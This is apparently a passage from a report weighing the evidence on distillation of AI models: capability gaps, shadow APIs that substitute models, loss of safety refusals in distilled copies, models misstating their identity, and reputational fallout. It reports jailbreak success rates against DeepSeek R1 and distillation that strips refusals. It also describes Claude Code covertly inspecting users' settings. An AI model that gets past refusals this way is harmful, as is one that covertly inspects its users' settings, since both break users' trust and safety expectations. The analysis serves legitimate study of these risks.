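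The timing in SCSP's figures fits the copying explanation poorly. The gap shrank from 26 points to 3 between September 2023 and January 2025. The US agencies date the copying from "at least late 2024", and the campaigns that Anthropic reported came to light in 2026. So most of the catching up came before most of the known copying, and the gap grew again during 2025. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't establish what caused it.

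In Raschka's data, the best Chinese open-weight model was 84 days closer to the leaders than the best American one. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whom Thompson quotes, argue that American developers of open models are at a disadvantage because they can't distil the leading closed models and must wait to learn from Chinese ones. The 84-day difference doesn't reliably measure the benefit of ignoring the owners' terms, because Amazon and Moonshot differ in many other ways. The strongest American developers also keep their best models closed, so Ergo doesn't represent the best that an American company can do without copying. If American developers also learn from Chinese models that learned from Claude, they share some of the benefit, and the 84 days would understate it.

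In the autumn of 2026, after American owners tightened their defences, Chinese developers released no major flagship model for over two months. Many observers took this as proof that the developers depended on distillation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 took as proof of the opposite. Neither conclusion is safe, because two months is a short gap between flagship models, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected earlier or from owners with weaker defences. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argues that distillation can also give a developer a better starting position for its later models. If so, the developer would keep benefiting from old copying after its access ended, and a successful ban would at first appear to have no effect.

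A convincing comparison would follow two groups of developers with similar computing power for a year or more after one group lost access to the owners' models. Suppose the lag of the group without access grew from four months to seven, while that of the other group grew from five to six. The estimated effect of losing access would be

(7 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 2 months

Subtracting the second group's change removes whatever affected everyone, such as faster progress by the leaders. The same method would work within a single developer, by comparing the skills its copying campaign targeted, such as coding, with those it ignored. That would also hold the developer's staff and chips constant. Either version needs private tests, so that training on known questions doesn't distort the result. It also needs the dates on which owners closed accounts, which the owners have, and records of what each developer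 trained on, which the developers have.

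## Reputation: what copying does to the name of owner and copier

Customers can't fully test a model before they rely on it, so they judge it partly by the name of the company that sells it. When a model is copied, people may mistake a poor or unsafe copy for the original. Customers may also conclude that a company that can't protect its model can't protect their data either, and the original may seem less distinctive once other models write and reason like it. But copying may improve the owner's reputation if people take it as a sign that the model is good. Researchers have measured how often buyers get a substitute under a famous name, but not how much this changes their opinion of the owner. The best evidence on security, distinctiveness and signs of quality comes from other industries.

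### Substitutes under a famous name

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of model access, which they call "shadow APIs". They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three services, mainly by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised.

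| What the answers matched | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 4 | GLM-4-9B, sold as GPT-5 |
| A larger or newer model from the same company | 4 | GPT-5, sold as GPT-5-mini |
| An older or non-reasoning model from the same company | 3 | DeepSeek-Chat, sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner |

The 45.8% therefore overstates how often buyers got something worse than they had paid for. The test also wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of false ones when the researchers tried it on services they had set up themselves.

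The identification test found that all three services were running Google's genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored only about 37% through each of them on questions from a medical licensing exam, compared with 83.8% through the official API. The cause of the gap is unknown. The services also made Gemini look safer than it was on one test of harmful answers, where it scored about 0.67 through them and 0.90 through the official API.

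*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found far less substitution on OpenRouter, which tells customers which company is running each model. Parikh identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Of 96 services offering 13 open models, 92 matched the model they claimed to run. In the only confirmed substitution, a service ran Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A company that hosts an open model can download it for free, so it has less reason to cheat than someone who has to buy GPT-5 through false accounts. The audit cost $7.20, so large buyers could afford to check their suppliers regularly.

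A reseller who supplies GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 has copied GPT-5's name but not the model. The audits are still relevant, because a cloner could sell a student model in the same way. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that shadow APIs damage the owners' reputation, but they didn't measure this. An owner loses a sale only if a user notices the bad answers, blames the owner and would otherwise have bought from it. Many users of these services live where they couldn't have bought from the owner. Research papers may spread the damage further, because readers may believe a false score published under GPT-5's name, and 116 of the 187 papers had passed peer review. Such errors can also make the owner's model look better than it is, as the Gemini result shows.

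### Whether safeguards survive in a copy

The worst case for an owner would be a copy that keeps the original's abilities, loses its refusals and becomes known as the owner's work. Experiments suggest that refusals often fail to transfer, even when the cloner tries to copy them. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested how often the models gave unsafe answers to a different set of harmful prompts.

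| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (the teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The change for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers attributed part of the damage to answers in which the teacher discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. These made up about a third of the training data. Removing them reduced the damage and made two of the students safer than before.

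In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models distilled from stronger reasoning models with similar models with ordinary instruction training. On a test of harmful requests, the ordinary models scored 80% for safety and the distilled ones 20%. Results in Chinese were more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were about 2% less accurate than their base models at recognising risky content, but gave somewhat fewer harmful answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a larger or more capable teacher doesn't always produce a safer student.

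A company selling a copied model may not notice which behaviors the copy has lost. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) found that small distilled models could pass overall checks for stereotyping even when they no longer declined to guess in response to ambiguous questions about people.

Government tests of models from accused companies show weak safeguards but not their cause. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), compared with 8% for an American reference model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved writing software exploits. Kimi K3 also helped with such work without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a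 wide margin*. These developers may have done less safety training of their own. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away. The three models carry their developers' names, so a bad result should hurt DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot more than the owner of any model they learned from.

### Models that claim to be someone else's

Users sometimes see a model name another company as its developer and take this as proof of copying. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic. The 11 included models from American developers and Mistral in France, so the problem isn't specific to China.

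How often a model claims a false identity depends heavily on how the tester asks. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, pictures and puzzles, and pressed models that avoided answering. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano almost never did. The rate for Kimi fell from 61% to 11% between versions K2.5 and K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% to 14% between 3.5-Plus and 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly to give the right name. If so, developers can easily correct the fault, and a correct answer doesn't show that a model is original.

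A wrong answer about its own identity doesn't show that a model is a copy either. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong trained an open base model, OLMo-3-32B, on answers to 1,000 everyday questions after removing any that mentioned AI companies or models.

| Who wrote the answers | Claims to be GPT | Claims to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
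| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |

After training on answers written by people, the model still claimed to be GPT almost half the time, probably because its general training text mentioned ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Training on Claude's answers then led the model to associate its own style with Claude's name. Lambert thinks cloners' models say they are Claude because the cloners obtained Claude's hidden reasoning, but Zhong got the same effect from ordinary answers.

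A model's claims about its own identity may still contain some information about its source. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* describes experiments in which one model answered in the style of another, such as Gemini in the style of Claude. Students trained on these answers picked up some of the imitated style but still tended to name the model that had written them. Most of these results come from a single training run, so they are a starting point for a test of copying.

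A model may also adopt another model's name without adopting its opinions. Zhong got a Qwen model to identify itself as Claude 40% of the time, but its positions on sensitive Chinese topics didn't change. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, whereas Claude hedged each time. A user who believed the false name would therefore attribute to Anthropic opinions that Claude didn't express.

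*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the effect on reputation. It found confusion about identity in seven of 27 models and surveyed people about their reactions. Respondents said this confusion would reduce their trust more than logical errors or inconsistent answers would, especially in education and professional work. Over 49% were disappointed in the developer, and some suspected plagiarism. These are stated reactions, and people may keep using a model they say they distrust. The disappointment was also with the developer of the confused model, so the survey measures damage to the reputation of a suspected copier, not of the owner whose name the model gives.

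Li, Zhuang and colleagues concluded that the confusion was a hallucination, not a sign of copying, because the confused models' answers differed from those of the models they claimed to be. Those differences rule out simple relabelling, but a model trained partly on another model's answers can still differ from it in many ways.

### What shoes and cyberattacks suggest

Yi Qian's *Counterfeiters: Foes or Friends?* (2014) separates two effects of copying that market data on AI usually mix together: copies advertise the brand, but they also replace some genuine sales. The study used Chinese shoe companies' sales of individual product lines from 1993 to 2004. In 1995 the government moved enforcement away from footwear, which let in counterfeiters. Companies with poor government connections were more exposed, so Qian could compare how their sales changed with how sales changed at well-connected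 companies. Advertising was the stronger effect for expensive shoes, and substitution was stronger for cheap ones.

By analogy, fakes might help an owner's most expensive model and hurt its budget one. Shadow APIs are the closest parallel, because resellers use the owner's name to attract customers. But few people who read a text know which model wrote it, whereas anyone in the street can see a shoe's brand. A student model sold under its developer's own name advertises the original only if people learn where it came from. Owners publicize the connection when they accuse copiers, but nobody has measured whether the accusations bring in customers. AsiaOne notes in *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, is popular with Chinese programmers despite the company's restrictions. That popularity could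 just as easily be a reason for copying Claude as a result of it.

There is less evidence on distinctiveness. The 2023 imitation experiments showed that student models readily learn ChatGPT's layout and tone, so a recognisable style gives an owner little lasting advantage. However, given 40 one-word answers, Parikh's method identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Software can therefore tell models apart, but no study has tested whether customers find an original less distinctive after encountering its imitators.

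The best comparison for doubts about security is a study by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) of American companies' share prices after successful cyberattacks. When attackers took customers' personal financial information, the company lost about 1% of its market value in the days around the announcement. This loss was much larger than the direct costs of the attack, and the researchers attribute the difference to reputation. Companies whose sales growth slowed more had larger losses. Attacks that didn't expose such information had little effect on share prices.

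On that evidence, copying alone should do little harm to customers' trust. A distillation campaign takes answers that the owner sold, and stolen weights belong to the owner, not to customers. The risk is greater if a thief who reached the weights could also have read customers' conversations. The method is hard to apply directly because it needs a share price that reflects the model business. Gemini is only one part of Google, which is publicly traded, and the fall in share prices after DeepSeek-R1 mostly hit companies that sold chips and electricity.

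### The charge of hypocrisy

When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its models in February 2026, much of the reaction was mockery. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators who pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused of taking other people's work. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It also faced a case over collecting Reddit posts.

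Anthropic replies that it objects to the fraudulent accounts and broken rules, not to distillation itself. That distinction is real, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because the authors complained about both how Anthropic obtained their work and how the company used it. The cloners at least paid something for most of the answers they took, though often under false names, while the authors got nothing from Anthropic until they sued.

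Sokhansanj argues more broadly that AI developers learned from published research, free software and the public's writing, so it would be one-sided to give them new rights to stop others from learning from their models. Someone could accept this argument against new property rights and still want owners to be able to close false accounts.

The evidence that the charge harmed Anthropic is anecdotal. Lichtenberg quotes one Reddit comment and reports a generally sceptical mood. This is weak evidence about the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue. The charge may matter more in politics, where owners need legislators' sympathy.

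### When the defence does the damage

Measures against copying can reduce trust in the owner. In late June 2026, developers reported that Claude Code contained hidden checks. It inspected the user's time zone and proxy settings, which can suggest that someone is in China, and added subtle markers to the prompts it sent to Anthropic. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, replied that this was an experiment begun in March to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), the company had since introduced stronger measures and had already planned to remove the checks.

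Alibaba then told its employees to stop using Claude Code from 10 July and to use its own tool, Qoder. It put Claude Code on a list of "high-risk" software, according to Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*. The ban probably cost Anthropic little directly, since its rules already barred Alibaba from using Claude. Alibaba also had other reasons for the ban, since Anthropic had accused it of copying a few weeks earlier and Qoder competes with Claude Code. The more serious danger is that permitted customers will wonder what else Claude Code inspects on their computers. Nobody has published figures on whether any of them left.

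Defences that act on suspicion can also affect mostly honest customers, because cloners are rare. Suppose 100 of an owner's 100,000 customers are cloners, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 cloners and 999 honest customers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. If the owner asks the flagged customers for more proof of identity, most will be mildly annoyed. If it secretly gives them worse answers, as the US agencies recommend for suspected cloners, it risks a scandal when an honest customer finds out.

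### What an accusation costs the cloner

If accused, a cloner could lose customers, investors and access to other companies' models. Apparently no study isolates any of these losses, and the available cases support different conclusions.

Customers don't seem to have deserted Moonshot. The White House accused it of copying in July 2026, and demand for Kimi K3 reportedly exceeded the company's capacity the same month. Some buyers may still have stayed away, and American companies have other reasons to avoid Chinese suppliers, including worries about data and future sanctions.

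Investors also stayed interested in Chinese developers. CAISI notes that Z.ai was worth about $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. Anthropic had accused four other Chinese companies by then, but the US agencies didn't name Z.ai until September, so the rise shows only that the earlier accusations hadn't driven investors away from the whole industry. An event study could measure the effect more directly, because MiniMax had been listed for over a month when Anthropic accused it on 23 February, and Z.ai for eight months when the agencies named it. But a fall in the share price could reflect fear of sanctions or of losing access to American models as well as damage to the company's reputation.

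Cheap tests may also spread suspicion to companies that did nothing wrong. The American company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 as its own and hasn't said what it built the model from. In Parikh's test, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B each gave answers closest to the other's. Parikh cautions that this doesn't prove that one came from the other. Even if Writer did build Palmyra X5 from Qwen3, it would have needed no further permission, because Alibaba published those weights for others to build on, but a customer who saw only the test result might not know that.
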